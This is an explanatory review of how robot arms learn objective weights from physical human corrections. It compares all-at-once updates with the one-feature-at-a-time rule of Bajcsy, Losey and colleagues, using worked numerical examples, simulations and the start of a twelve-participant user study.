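# Unintended feature changes in physical corrections of robots, and learning one feature at a time

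## How a push on a robot arm changes more than the person meant

A person can correct a robot arm while it works by pushing, pulling or twisting it. Researchers who work on learning from physical corrections study what the robot should infer from the correction so that it finishes the task the way the person prefers.

A common example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The arm holds the cup so high that the cup would break if it slipped, so a person pushes the arm down. The push brings the cup closer to the table, as the person wanted, but it also turns the wrist slightly and tilts the cup. The robot's measurements record both changes without showing which one the person intended. A robot that treats every change as an instruction will learn to carry the cup low, but also to put less weight on keeping it upright.

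Robots have traditionally avoided this problem by learning nothing from contact. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its old path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that this wastes information, because people usually push a robot when it is doing something wrong, and the push is evidence about what it should be doing. The paper's method learns from pushes during the task, so unintended changes begin to matter.

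### From a push to a change of weights

A *feature* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures one property of the robot's motion, such as closeness to the table or uprightness of the cup. Each feature has a *feature weight*, which sets how strongly, and in which direction, the feature affects the robot's choice of path. A positive weight on closeness to the table makes the robot favor low paths, a negative weight makes it favor high ones, and a weight of zero means that closeness to the table has no effect. The weights together are the robot's *learned objective*. The designer chooses the features in advance, and the robot learns only the weights.

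Before and during the task, the robot computes a *planned trajectory*, the path that scores best under its current weights. To score a path, it adds up each feature's values over all the points, multiplies each total by the feature's weight, and sums the results. The symbol Φ denotes the list of feature totals for a path.

When a person pushes, the robot computes a second path, the *corrected trajectory*, by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push while keeping the start and end fixed. The original papers call this path the "intended trajectory". That name is slightly misleading, because the person never shows the robot a whole path, and the bent path includes whatever the push did by accident. The bending also spreads a momentary slip over neighbouring points, so a brief tilt of the cup can count several times in the total.

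The *feature difference*, ΔΦ, is the list of totals for the corrected trajectory minus the list for the planned one. The update that Bajcsy and colleagues derived uses this difference directly:

new weights = old weights + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The positive number α sets the size of the step. A feature's weight goes up if its total is higher on the corrected path than on the planned one, and goes down if its total is lower. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same line of work, calls this *all-at-once learning* because one push can change every weight.

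As a hypothetical example of what happens to the cup, suppose the path has ten points, α is 0.1, and the robot initially gives no weight to the table and moderate weight to keeping the cup upright.

| Feature | Total on planned path | Total on corrected path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 3 | 5 | +2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Uprightness of cup | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

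The first row shows what the person wanted to teach. The second shows *unintended learning*, a change in weight caused by an *unintended change*, which is a part of the feature difference that the person did not mean to cause. Four more pushes with the same side effect would reduce the weight on uprightness to zero, and after a fifth the robot would begin to prefer a tilted cup.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person has an objective, hidden from the robot, made up of the same features. They also assume that the person is more likely to produce a corrected trajectory the better it scores on that objective and the less effort it takes. The robot then searches for the weights under which the corrected trajectories outscore the planned ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for moving far from its initial guess. After some approximations, the solution is to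 shift each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. The constant α comes from the penalty, and a large α means that the penalty is weak.

Two older methods use nearly the same update. In Maximum Margin Planning, the robot learns from complete demonstrations, and in coactive learning, a person improves a path that the robot proposes. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the update differently and applied it to forces that a person exerts during a task.

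The assumption is weak because it applies to the whole corrected trajectory, and a person pressing down on a moving arm has probably not judged the entire bent path to be an improvement. If they had, every difference between the two paths would be informative, including the tilt.

The first test of the method could not expose this weakness. Bajcsy and colleagues used a JACO2, an arm with seven joints, which began each of three tasks with a wrong objective, so that it let the cup tip, carried it too high, or took it over a laptop. The researchers had no access to participants' private preferences, so they set the correct objective themselves and showed participants the desired motion. In all three tasks, people used less effort and spent less time in contact with the arm when it learned than when it used impedance control. Losey and colleagues report ten participants and explain that each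 task had a single weight to learn, alongside a fixed term for path length. A push that tilted the cup during the table task therefore could not change an uprightness weight, because that task had none. The result is good evidence that robots should learn from pushes, but it does not show what happens when several weights can change at once.

### Two causes of unintended change

#### Imprecise movement

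A cup held by a robot arm can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Someone who wants only to lower the cup has to push the arm straight down, without pushing sideways or twisting, while the arm is moving and resisting. The push may move any of the arm's joints.

*Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) is the study that later papers cite most often for this difficulty. Kinesthetic teaching means guiding a robot's limbs by hand to show it a skill. The researchers asked 34 students with no background in robotics or machine learning to teach a humanoid robot by moving its seven-jointed right arm. The robot recorded the whole movement in one condition, and only the poses at which the participant said "Record frame" in the other.

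Some of the skills were gestures, such as a salute or a throw, and two animation experts rated the results on seven-point scales. Both gave higher average ratings to the gestures built from separate poses, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of the three scales, closeness to perfection. Akgun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of moving such an arm smoothly, and they describe the separate poses as robust to "noisy and unintended motions". Whole movements worked better for skills with a definite goal, such as touching a point or closing a box, where 16 of the 34 participants fully succeeded with whole movements and 9 with separate poses. People could evidently bring the hand where it had to go, but the rest of the motion suffered, roughly as in the cup example, where the height comes out right but the tilt does not.

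Some citations overstate the evidence. The 2012 study by Akgun and colleagues measured success, expert opinion, time and the amount of practice, and the researchers proposed unintended motion as an explanation for part of the result. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) cites the study as showing that kinesthetic demonstrations suffer from extraneous movement. The study's participants also guided a passive arm through a complete skill, whereas a short push on an arm that is following its own plan could be easier or harder to control.

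Practice may not fully remove the imprecision, because some of it comes from how the human body controls movement. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, participants held the end of a robot arm as it moved around a horizontal ellipse and were told to exert no force against it. The robot was stiff enough that their forces could not alter its path, which let the researchers isolate the human side of the interaction. The interaction was smoother when the robot slowed down in the curves and sped up on the flatter stretches, as human hands do, than when it followed either of two unnatural speed patterns. This suggests that the force a person exerts on a robot arm depends partly on how well the arm's motion matches the person's habits of movement, and not only on what the person wants. However, the participants were following a path rather than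 correcting one, so the study did not measure how far a correction differs from what the person intended.

#### Feature coupling

The second cause is *feature coupling*, which means that one feature often cannot change without another changing too. It would remain even if people had perfect control of their hands. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of an arm that comes too close to a laptop. Pulling the arm away also moves it further from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction, so the robot can fit the correction perfectly while learning the wrong reason. More objects on the table make the ambiguity worse, because the arm's distance to each of them changes as well.

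Geometry is enough to explain these unintended changes. The arm's distances to the laptop and to the table edge both depend on its position, so a push that changes one will usually change the other. If the robot planned a straight line from start to goal, a correction that keeps those two points always makes the path longer. A robot with a feature for path length will register the increase, whatever the person intended.

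Only some pairs of features are coupled in this strict sense. Dragging an arm away from a laptop, for example, always changes its distance to some other objects. But an arm with seven joints can often lower a cup and keep it level, so the tilt in the opening example comes mostly from imprecision. The person could avoid it with a steadier grip, or perhaps a second hand.

Errors from the two causes also add up differently. Random slips go in different directions on different pushes, so they partly cancel over many corrections, although a task that lasts seconds does not allow many. A coupled change tends to have the same sign every time. If each drag away from the laptop also takes the arm further from the edge, each drag moves the weight for the edge in the same direction, and repeating the correction strengthens the mistake. More practice or a lighter arm would help with the slips. The robot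 can only deal with coupling if it has a way to choose between explanations that fit the push equally well, or another source of information. Ngui and colleagues propose getting that information by having the person move the objects instead of the arm.

### What the person pays for a wrong weight

Under impedance control, an accidental tilt does little lasting harm because the arm returns to its plan when the person lets go. A robot that learns from the push makes the tilt part of its objective and plans the rest of its motion from that objective. Losey and colleagues count it as an advantage that learned weights carry over to later parts of the task. For example, after someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it also moves closer to a second table later on. An unintended change carries over in the same way, so the cup may tilt in places where nobody touched the arm.

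The person then has to push again to *undo* what the robot wrongly learned. The robot applies the same update to these pushes as to the first. Turning the cup upright may also lift it a little, and the robot will then lower the weight on closeness to the table, which was the only thing it had learned correctly. In the worst case, the person goes back and forth between correcting two features, and does more work than if the robot had changed only the weight they had in mind. The same group proposed a rule in 2018 that aims to change only that weight.

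People also get little information about what has gone wrong. They can see the arm's motion and feel its resistance, but they cannot see the weights. Losey and colleagues designed their system to preserve that resistance. After each correction, the robot recomputes the path from the original start rather than from the arm's current position, so the arm keeps pulling towards its new plan. If it constantly replanned from the current position, the person would feel no resistance and would have trouble judging whether another correction was necessary. Even with the resistance, a person can notice that the arm is heading the wrong way without knowing which weight is wrong.

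### Recent data on how people correct robots

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent collection of corrections. Sixty participants each watched a seven-jointed Kinova arm try to place 64 coloured shapes into holes, and intervened when they saw fit. They made over 1,950 corrections in 3,840 trials. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers told all participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following paths fixed in advance.

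People gave the competent robot less time than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it more and wait longer. When the robot took the short, direct paths that motion planners normally produce, people corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. They failed to correct the incompetent robot in 11% of the trials in which it was about to fail, against 3% for the competent robot. They also corrected the competent robot in 10% of the trials in which it was about to succeed, against 2% for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. For learning methods, this means that some pushes don't correct a real error and that the absence of a push is weak evidence of approval.

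Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from this line of experiments, all from the first 90% of the robot's path. They report 120 participants, but the 2025 study they cite as their source had 60. They studied what a robot can learn from the motion before a push as well as from the push itself. Comparing the corrected motion with the motion it replaced was particularly useful for working out where the person wanted the shape to go. The motion leading up to the push was better for predicting when the push would come, with an average error of a little under one second in the best set of runs. In an earlier analysis, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that timing helps a robot guess the goal from the first moments of a correction, but adds little once the robot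 needs to know the goal precisely.

These data concern when and how people intervene and do not measure unintended feature changes. In both 2026 analyses, the robot infers the position of a goal and has no separate weights for features such as tilt or height that a careless push could disturb. The 2025 study comes closest because it measures precision by comparing the position and rotation of the robot's hand at the end of a correction with the correct ones. Greater physical effort was weakly associated with greater precision. But the measure combines position and rotation into a single score, so it cannot distinguish errors in position from errors in rotation. To count unintended changes, an experiment would have to establish which feature each person meant to correct and then record every feature separately.

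## The rule that updates one feature per correction

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) proposed that a robot should change only one feature weight in response to each correction. The robot still computes the feature difference from each push, but before updating, it infers which feature the person most likely meant to change and ignores the changes in the others. Losey and colleagues give the fuller derivation and call the result *one-at-a-time learning*.

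### A single intended feature

The derivation assumes that the person means to change only one feature at a time. If people had perfect control of the arm, the feature difference ΔΦ would have a single non-zero entry, and the robot could read the intended feature directly from it. In practice, a push usually changes several entries. Losey and colleagues therefore distinguish ΔΦ, which the robot computes from the push, from the *intended feature difference* ΔΦₕ, which is non-zero only for the feature the person meant to change. The robot has to infer ΔΦₕ from ΔΦ.

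All-at-once learning assumes that the person prefers the whole corrected path to the planned one. The new assumption allows for pushes that change other features by accident, but it rules out pushes meant to change two features at once. In a February 2018 blog post, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a reason to move in this direction: a robot's objective will often contain many features, and a push may carry information about only some of their weights.

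To recognise the intention behind an imperfect push, the robot needs to know what a perfect one would do. The planned path is the best path under the current weights. If the robot raised the weight on feature i slightly and planned again, it would get a slightly different path with slightly different feature totals. The vector J_i is the rate at which the totals change:

J_i = ∂Φ(planned) / ∂(weight i)

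This vector has one entry for each feature. The i-th entry is the effect of weight i on its own feature, and the other entries are its side effects on the other features. If a person wanted to change only weight i and pushed perfectly, the resulting ΔΦ would point exactly along J_i.

The side effects let the model account for feature coupling. For example, the J vector for distance from a laptop also has an entry for path length, so the robot should expect a person who cares only about the laptop to lengthen the path when dragging the robot, and should not take the longer path as a sign that the person likes long paths.

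### Choosing the most likely feature

Real pushes follow J_i only roughly. Losey and colleagues model them as

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The left side is the probability of the feature difference ΔΦ if the person meant feature i, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The dot product J_i · ΔΦ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For a push of a given size, it is largest when the features changed in the proportions that J_i predicts, and it is zero when the vectors are at right angles. The vertical bars remove the sign because a person may want a feature to count for less as well as for more, so a push directly against J_i is equally strong evidence for feature i as a push along it.

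The robot computes this score for every feature and picks the feature with the highest one:

i* = the feature i with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ|

This treats all features as equally likely targets before the push, although a designer could give a higher prior probability to features that people often correct. It also leaves out the constants that would make each probability distribution sum to one, which can differ between features. A weight that strongly affects the path has a long J vector and gets a high score from almost any push. The missing constants would partly offset that advantage.

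Finding J_i is difficult while the person is still holding the arm, because the robot would have to work out how the best path responds to a change in each weight. Losey and colleagues avoid this calculation by assuming that a change in weight i mainly changes feature i. They replace J_i with a unit vector, with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The dot product then becomes the i-th entry of ΔΦ, and the robot picks the feature whose total changed most, in either direction.

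The robot then keeps the entry for the chosen feature and sets the others to zero. In geometric terms, it projects ΔΦ onto one axis:

ΔΦₕ = (0, …, ΔΦ_i*, …, 0)

new weights = old weights + αΔΦₕ

Without the unit vectors, the intended feature difference would point along J_i* and usually have several non-zero entries, so the robot would again change several weights at once. Using unit vectors guarantees that only one weight changes, but it also discards the information about coupling, because the unit vectors have zeros where J_i records side effects.

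The resulting rule is easy to program. A later software package for the JACO2 arm by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, *beta adaptive pHRI*, offers both methods as settings, "all" and "max", of the same learner.

### One push in numbers

Suppose someone pushes the arm down and tilts the cup a little. In this example, each feature's total over the whole path ranges from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5.

| Feature | Change in total (ΔΦ) | Change in weight, all-at-once | Change in weight, one-at-a-time |
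|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Uprightness of cup | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0 |

Closeness to the table changed more than the tilt did, so the robot updates only the weight for closeness. That weight moves by the same amount as under all-at-once learning, so a single push does not teach the intended feature any faster, but the person has no wrong change of 0.06 to undo. If the tilt had changed more, the robot would have learned the tilt and nothing about the table, which is worse than all-at-once learning.

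The benefit grows when every push has the same side effect. Learning one feature at a time keeps these errors from adding up, as long as the side effect of each push is smaller than the intended change.

With equal prior probabilities and equal constants, the probability that the person meant the table is e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + e^0.12), or about 55%. The robot still makes the full update, just as it would at 99%. If it had divided the update according to the probabilities, it would have raised the weight on the table by about 0.08 and lowered the weight on the cup by about 0.03.

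The 55% is not a realistic measure of doubt either, because it depends on the units. If the path had ten points and the robot added up the feature values instead of averaging them, both changes would be ten times as large, and the same push would give 86%. A parameter for how accurately people push would set the scale, but the formula has none. Without it, the robot can still pick the largest change but cannot tell a clear case from a close one. If closeness changes by 0.21 and uprightness by −0.20, the robot updates only the weight on the table. If the two sizes are swapped, it updates only the weight on the cup, although the pushes are almost identical.

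### When the simplification changes the answer

The full score and the simplified one can favour different features. Suppose J_table = (1, 0) and J_cup = (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is for the table and both vectors are scaled to length 1. A higher weight on the table then lowers the path without changing the cup's angle. A higher weight on the cup makes the cup more upright but also lowers the path. Suppose a push produces ΔΦ = (0.30, 0.20).

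| Version of the rule | Score for table | Score for cup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the full J vectors | 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.34 | Cup |
| With unit vectors | 0.30 | 0.20 | Table |

With the full vectors, the robot picks the cup because a preference for an upright cup would explain both changes, while a preference for a lower path would explain only the drop in height. With unit vectors, the robot treats the drop in height as evidence only about the table.

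If the planned path is the best one under the current weights, a small increase in the cup's weight changes the table total by exactly as much as the same increase in the table's weight changes the cup total, because both effects equal the same second derivative of the best achievable score. The zero in J_table must therefore be a rounded value. It can be that small only if, before the scaling to length 1, the table total responds far more strongly to its own weight than the cup total does to its own. If there were only two features, and both responded equally strongly to their own weights, the two versions would always agree, apart from ties, but with three or more features they can disagree even when the responses are equally strong.

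### Why the features need a common scale

The simplified rule compares changes in different kinds of quantity, such as height and angle, so the result depends on how the designer scales them. Limiting every feature to the range from 0 to 1 does not solve this problem. Suppose uprightness falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the cup turns from upright to upside down, while closeness to the table goes from 0 to 1 over 40 centimetres. Someone who straightens the cup by 18 degrees changes uprightness by 0.1. If their hand also drops by five centimetres, closeness changes by 0.125, so the robot updates closeness even though the person meant to straighten the cup.

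Losey and colleagues normalise all the features to have the same sensitivity. A designer could do this by dividing each feature by the change that a typical deliberate push causes in it. If a feature's scale is too small, all-at-once learning updates that feature's weight slowly, but one-at-a-time learning may never update it, however often people try to correct the feature, because another feature may always change more. Even a carefully chosen scale may not suit the whole task, because the same push can turn the robot's hand more in one arm posture than in another.

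### Several features in one task

The robot chooses which feature to update at every timestep, so the rule does not restrict it to one feature for the whole task. Losey and colleagues point out that the person can adjust a different feature each time. A "correction" in their algorithm is therefore the force during one timestep, and a push that lasts several timesteps causes several updates. Someone who presses the arm down and then straightens the cup can teach both features without letting go.

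Long pushes also make unintended updates more likely. As the arm approaches the right height and the person presses less hard, the change in height shrinks. A slight twist of the hand may then be the largest change left, and the robot will learn from it because the rule sets no minimum size for a change. The resulting update will be small.

When someone uses a single push to correct two features, the one-at-a-time rule learns from only one of the corrections. If the cup is too high and also tilted, a skilful push might produce ΔΦ = (0.30, 0.24). With α at 0.5, all-at-once learning would raise the two weights by 0.15 and 0.12, as the person wanted. One-at-a-time learning raises only the weight for the table feature. The robot does not store the other change for later, so the person has to push again in a way that changes uprightness most.

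People can avoid this loss by correcting one thing at a time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprints the original paper's abstract, which describes the approach as letting the human-robot team "focus on learning one feature at a time". This wording suggests that the researchers were considering how the person teaches as well as how the robot calculates.

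### The likeness to greedy coordinate ascent

The rule closely resembles greedy coordinate ascent, a standard optimisation method. To find the maximum of a function with many variables, gradient ascent changes all the variables in proportion to their slopes, while greedy coordinate ascent changes only the variable with the steepest slope. Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) analyse this way of choosing a variable for minimisation problems in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, and call it the Gauss-Southwell rule.

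For the robot, the function is the difference between the scores of the corrected path and the planned path:

score difference = weights · ΔΦ

The slope of this function with respect to weight i is the i-th entry of ΔΦ. All-at-once learning steps along the whole gradient, and one-at-a-time learning steps along its largest entry.

The two fields change one variable at a time for different reasons. Nutini and colleagues consider problems in which this saves computation. It saves the robot none, because the robot has to compute all of ΔΦ before it can choose an entry. The robot drops the other entries because it treats them as accidental. The proofs that the greedy choice usually beats a random one also assume a single fixed function with a definite minimum, but each push gives the robot a new function, so the proofs don't guarantee that a robot will learn quickly from people.

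Some of the analysis is still useful for robots. Nutini and colleagues obtain a faster method by dividing each slope by the square root of a constant that limits how quickly the slope can change with its own variable. Giving the features a common scale plays a similar role, because in both cases the raw size of a slope is a poor guide to which variable to change. Nutini and colleagues also consider a program that sometimes misjudges which slope is steepest. If its errors do not shrink over time, it may end up "repeatedly updating the same wrong coordinate" and never reach the minimum. This could also happen to a robot through feature coupling, if the same unintended change is the largest in push after push. Their suggested remedy is to switch to a random choice of variable, which makes little sense for a robot trying to work out what a person meant.

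### Another use of the name "one-at-a-time"

Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) use "one-at-a-time" in a different sense in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. They write that earlier methods treat physical corrections as independent events and learn from them "one-at-a-time", meaning one push at a time rather than one feature at a time. All-at-once learning is also "one-at-a-time" in this sense, because the robot computes a separate update for each push and adds the updates together.

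Their example is a robot carrying a bag of groceries between two arms. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag. The person then has to move the other arm to relieve the pressure. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation, and learns from every feature, will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed. The 2018 rule would avoid this mistake if the distance to the obstacle changed more than the distance between the arms, but would make it in full if the distance between the arms changed more.

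Li and colleagues instead evaluate the pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, their robot adds up the scores of the corrected paths, discounting older ones, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. Weights that make the whole sequence look sensible become more probable, even if one push made something worse.

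In their experiments, this method did better than a baseline called Independent, which interprets each push separately. But Independent scores the whole corrected path and does not select a feature, so the comparison does not test the 2018 rule.

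## When the rule picks the wrong feature: a simulated noisy person

One-at-a-time learning helps only if the feature the person means to change is also the one that changes most. Losey and colleagues first tested this in a simulation, where they could set the person's true weights and how inaccurately the person pushes.

### The simulated task

The simulated robot is a point that carries a cup of coffee across a plane, from a fixed start to a fixed goal. It has no joints and cannot tilt the cup. Its objective has three features: the length of the path, the coffee's height above the table, and the robot's distance from the person. The weight on path length is fixed, so the robot has two weights to learn. The person wants the robot to carry the coffee closer to the table and does not mind how close the robot comes to them, so the true weights are 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person. The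 robot starts with both at 0, so it plans a straight line. Two other simulations in the same paper had only one weight to learn, so the two rules would have given identical updates in those.

At every timestep, the simulated person compares the robot's position with the path they want, and pushes the robot back towards that path only when the gap is larger than a set margin. An "optimal" person makes exactly the right push, while a "noisy" person's push is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around the right one, with a bias towards their own body. When the noisy person tries to lower the cup, they tend to pull it towards themselves as well.

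With the optimal person, the two rules produced the same behaviour. The person pushed during the first few timesteps, the robot learned both weights correctly, and it then followed the desired path without help. With the noisy person, the all-at-once robot needed corrections during an average of 5.24 timesteps per run over 100 runs, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer.

The runs with the optimal person also show that this task has little or no feature coupling. All-at-once learning changes a weight whenever the feature's total changes, and the weight for distance from the person stayed at zero, so a perfect push towards the table must have left that distance almost unchanged. The unintended changes in the noisy runs therefore came from imprecise pushing, and the simulation does not test what happens when even a perfect push changes two features.

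### Early mistakes and later undoing

The all-at-once robot needed more corrections because it could learn from an early push to move closer to the person. When a push lowers the cup and also pulls it inwards, the robot raises its weights for closeness to the table and closeness to the person. The new plan runs lower, as the person wanted, but it also bends towards their body. A few timesteps later, the cup may be at a good height but outside the margin because it is too close to the person, so they have to push again. One-at-a-time learning usually leaves the weight for closeness to the person at 0, so the new plan doesn't bend towards them.

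This matches what Losey and colleagues found. Early in the task, the all-at-once robot learned that distance from the person mattered, and in the second half the person struggled to undo this. If the bias towards the body also affects the pushes meant to move the robot away, those pushes will be too weak and may also disturb an all-at-once robot's weight for the table. A one-at-a-time robot can make the same initial mistake after an unusually crooked push, but the mistake is easier to correct because a push that mainly moves the robot away from the person will change only the weight for that distance.

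Delay also matters because the robot learns while it works. A weight that becomes correct near the goal improves only the short stretch of path that remains.

The averages measure how many timesteps the person pushed for, not how hard. They are still a reasonable measure of the nuisance, since a person who has to keep intervening cannot do anything else.

### What the simulated person leaves out

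Losey and colleagues gave the noisy person the kind of error that the rule is meant to handle, so the rule was likely to show some advantage. The simulation adds an estimate, for a very simple world, of how much extra work an early mistake can cause later. They assumed the bias rather than measuring it in real people. The paper gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which largely determines whether the rule helps.

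The starting weights also favour the rule. The weight for distance from the person starts at its correct value, so the robot only has to leave it unchanged, and even a robot that could not learn this weight would have had no trouble with the task. The simulation therefore doesn't test how much the rule hinders learning when the person wants to change both features.

Real people are also less consistent about when they push than the simulated person, who never pushes needlessly. Participants in a study by Wang and colleagues sometimes corrected a robot that was about to succeed. Wang and colleagues say, however, that research in this area commonly assumes people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from their objective. A needless push is particularly bad for one-at-a-time learning because it contains no intended change to outweigh the accidental ones, so the robot learns from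 whichever feature happens to change most.

The simulated person also differs from the one assumed in the derivation of the learning rules, who chooses pushes that score well on their objective. The simulated person guides the robot back to a path. This difference probably matters less, because Losey and colleagues tried both kinds of person in one of the simulations with a single weight and got very similar results. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse a trajectory is than the best one, judged by the person's true objective. With a person who behaved as the derivation assumes, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the learning rule and 0.55 for a slower offline method that keeps a probability for each possible objective.

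The setup of a later simulation favors all-at-once learning instead. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used one-at-a-time learning as a baseline for a new method. In one test, 100 simulated people taught a seven-jointed arm whether to reach or avoid a cup and a plate by pushing it during the first five timesteps. Most wanted the arm to reach one object and avoid the other, so there were two preferences to teach. The researchers defined the ideal push as the one that would bring a robot that updates every weight closest to the true weights, then added noise and bias. A one-at-a-time robot ignores part of such a push even when the person makes it perfectly. Mehta and colleagues describe the rule as a trade-off because it can filter out poor inputs but slows down learning. The reported pairwise tests compare the older rules with the new method, so they do not show whether one-at-a-time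 learning did better than all-at-once learning.

### How often the largest change is the wrong one

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how the trade-off depends on the size of the accidental change. Suppose every push changes the total of the intended feature by exactly 0.4 and accidentally changes one other feature by X, which is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean of X represents a steady bias, such as the pull towards the body, and the standard deviation represents the variation from push to push.

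The robot picks the wrong feature whenever X is above 0.4 or below −0.4. If the mean is 0.1, the upper limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the lower limit is 2.5 below it. The chances of passing them are 6.7% and 0.6%, so the robot picks the wrong feature on about 7% of pushes. Writing p for this probability, the average changes that a one-at-a-time robot learns from are:

intended change learned per push = 0.4 × (1 − p)

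unintended change learned per push = the average of X, counting X as zero whenever it lies between −0.4 and 0.4

An all-at-once robot always learns the full intended change of 0.4 and, on average, the mean of X. Multiplying any of these figures by α gives the change in the weight.

| Mean accident | Wrong feature chosen | Unintended change learned, all-at-once | Unintended change learned, one-at-a-time | Intended change learned, one-at-a-time |
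|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

When the mean accident is 0.1, the rule removes about 70% of the unintended learning and only 7% of the intended learning. When the mean accident is 0.4, as large as the intended change, the rule picks the wrong feature half the time. The robot still learns less of the accident than a robot that updates all features at once (0.28 against 0.40), but it learns only half of what the person meant to teach, so the accident affects what it learns more than the intended change does.

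In that last case, a designer would do better to keep all-at-once learning and halve α. The robot would then learn 0.20 of each change, which gives the same amount of intended learning and less unintended learning. Under these assumptions, one-at-a-time learning has the lower ratio of unintended to intended learning until the mean accident reaches about 0.34. Beyond that point its ratio is higher, and changing α can't lower it because α scales both kinds of learning equally.

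The rule behaves this way because it filters out small accidents but lets large ones through at full size. When accidents have a mean size of 0.1, the ones that get through average about 0.49, and on those pushes the robot learns nothing about the feature the person had in mind. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 26% chance that this happens at least once in four pushes. A single push like this can therefore do more damage than several ordinary pushes do under all-at-once learning.

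The rule also always reduces intended learning somewhat, because a Gaussian accident has some chance of exceeding any limit. Even when the accidents have no bias, the robot loses about 5% of the intended change. The average unintended change is then zero under both rules, but this rule lowers its standard deviation per push from 0.20 to about 0.10, which helps in tasks too short for random errors to cancel out.

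### Smaller corrections, more features and coupling

The robot picks the wrong feature more often when the person makes a smaller correction, because the accidental change is then larger relative to the intended one. If the accidental change has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, reducing the intended change from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the error rate from about 7% to about 38%. Fine adjustments near the end of a correction are therefore the most error-prone. The simulation by Losey and colleagues avoids many of these cases because the simulated person stops pushing once the robot is within a margin of the desired path.

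The robot is also more likely to pick the wrong feature when there are more of them. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that practical objectives may have more features than the two or three they tested with people. Suppose there are five other features, and every push accidentally changes each one by an independent random amount with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that at least one of them changes by more than 0.4 is about 32%, and the intended change learned per push falls to an average of 0.27. A robot that updates every weight at once would still learn the full 0.40, but it would make a small error in nearly every weight. Real accidents are unlikely to be independent, as the laptop example by Ngui and colleagues illustrates.

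Coupling can make the robot pick the right feature every time or the wrong one every time. For example, if the intended change is 0.4 and the side effect of a push is always the same size, the robot is always right when the side effect is 0.35 and always wrong when it is 0.45.

Li and colleagues' grocery bag example may be close to this boundary. If the person pushes one arm directly away from the obstacle and towards the other arm, its distances from the obstacle and from the other arm change by the same amount, and only the designer's scaling determines which feature the robot updates.

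## The user study with twelve participants

Losey and colleagues chose the errors that their simulated person made, so the group needed an experiment with a real robot arm to find out whether real people make errors that the rule can filter out. Bajcsy and colleagues presented one in February 2018, in the conference paper that introduced the rule, and Losey and colleagues described it in more detail in an October 2021 journal article.

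### The participants and the two tasks

Twelve members of the UC Berkeley community, aged between 18 and 30, took part. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had worked with the robot, a seven-jointed JACO2 arm, before. The same research group had used this arm in an earlier study with ten people, which compared learning with no learning. The tasks in that study had one learnable weight, and in such tasks the two rules make identical updates.

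This time the robot could learn two weights, one for the cup's distance from the table and one for the cup's orientation. Path length was also part of the objective. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on the table. In Task 1 only the distance weight was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high. In Task 2 both weights were wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high and at the wrong angle.

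Every participant did both tasks with both rules, making four conditions. This *within-subjects* design compares each person with themselves, so an unusually strong or clumsy participant affects the results for both rules. The researchers also balanced the order of the conditions across participants so that neither rule benefited from coming later, when people had practised more.

As in the earlier study, the researchers set the objective. Before each task, they showed the participant the path the arm would take and the path it should take instead, so participants were trying to reproduce a path they had just watched. That is a little different from getting a robot to do what they want. Someone at home who wants the cup lower would probably accept a range of heights, but the study counted any departure from the ideal height as an error, including a path that was too low.

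The researchers also told participants which two properties the robot could learn about, which rule it was using, and how the two rules differed. They wanted to limit how much people had to discover during the task. They did not recommend a technique, such as fixing the height before the angle. Everyone first practised on a simpler task, in which the arm carried a tilted cup and the robot could learn only the cup weight.

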